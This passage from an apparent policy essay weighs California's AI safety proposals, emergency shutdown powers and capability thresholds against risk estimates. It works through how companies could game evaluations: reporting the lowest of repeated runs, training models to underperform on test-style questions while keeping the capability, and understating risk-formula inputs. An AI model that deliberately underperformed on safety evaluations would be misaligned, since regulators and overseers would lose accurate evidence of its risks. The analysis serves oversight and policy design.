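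California's November recommendations would use compute in a new way by letting the state cap how much computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research, according to Wiblin, who supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The cap would create a numerical trigger for automated AI research, which lacks good outside tests. Companies and the state would then have to agree on what counts as AI doing research. An engineer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestions and an agent that runs experiments overnight may be easy to classify, but much of the work falls between these cases.

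The other rule concerns emergencies. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains. A company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties. California's recommendations include a similar power, which would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, that the company could challenge it in court, and that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

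Neither proposal names a test score or a probability. Judges already decide in other areas of law whether a danger is imminent, so a rule can be enforceable without a number or a list of domains. An emergency power could also cover a case like Hugging Face, which combined hacking with loss of control. But officials would still need evidence, and much of it would probably come from tests within domains. Requiring an imminent danger also means officials could act only late. If five companies each add a little risk every year, a catastrophe from any one of them may never be imminent.

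### Which kind of limit is easier to game?

A company can try to stay under a capability threshold by testing badly. Suppose a cyber trigger applies to any model that completes a simulated attack in at least 5 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score below 5 in about 17% of such tests. If the company repeated the ten-run test four times and reported only the lowest score, the chance of staying under the threshold would rise to about 52%. A company can also train a model to do poorly on the kinds of questions in the test while it remains able to do similar things elsewhere.

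Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use private tests, so a company with a weak trigger can claim much the same commitment to safety as one with a strict trigger. The strict company then has a reason to loosen its trigger.

Companies can game risk estimates in a different way. Anterola and colleagues' formula multiplies attempts, success rate, harm per success and a factor for who can use the model, which is 1 for public access and lower if the company restricts access. If a company set each of these four inputs 30% too low, its estimate would be about 76% too low (0.7⁴ is about 0.24). None of the four choices would look dishonest, since experts could easily disagree by more than 30% about each.

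Outside testers can check a capability score by rerunning the test, but they can't check the assumptions behind an overall risk number that way. This is the best enforcement argument for capability thresholds, and it depends on outsiders having access. It is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and it fails if a company withholds information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

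The advantage of separate triggers also depends on who bears the burden of proof. American regulators make an aircraft manufacturer show that its design is safe before the aircraft can carry passengers, so they can reject a poor estimate without proving it false. Under SB 53, California's attorney general has to prove a violation after it occurs, which is easier with a test result than with an estimate. Separate triggers therefore help more under laws like SB 53 than they would if companies needed approval before release.

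Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold in each domain, with a shared procedure for measuring it, though companies could still set stricter thresholds. Companies could no longer choose the easiest test, and auditors could compare companies directly. A regulator or standards body would have to set the minimum thresholds, a choice American law now leaves to developers.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

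A trigger is easy to read partly because it leaves out how far a model is above or below the threshold. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon. Models that raise the chance by 5% and by 95% would both stay below the trigger, while models that multiply it by 2.1 and by 20 would both reach it and might need only the same safeguards. OpenAI's two cyber levels and Meta's three reduce this problem, but models within the same level can still pose different risks.

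The result is also least reliable near the threshold. In the cyber example, where the trigger requires 5 successes in 10 runs, a model with a true success rate of 45% would cross in about half of all tests. The published result would be only "crossed" or "not crossed", although another set of runs could easily reverse it.

The loss of information is more serious for total risk. Suppose five developers each report that their model is below the trigger in four domains, and that each trigger stands for a 0.25% yearly chance of catastrophe. If every model is at 5% of its limit in each domain, the risks add up to 0.25% a year. If every model is at 95%, they add up to 4.75%, nineteen times as much. The regulator would receive the same twenty passes in both cases.

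Companies could report their scores, the number of runs and the range of uncertainty along with the yes-or-no result. California already receives summaries from large developers, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it could ask for these figures in those summaries. Publishing the figures might show attackers which model was closest to being useful for a weapon, so a regulator would probably have to keep some secret. Unlike a list of passes, the scores would show whether models were approaching several thresholds at once, though the scores would not be probabilities.
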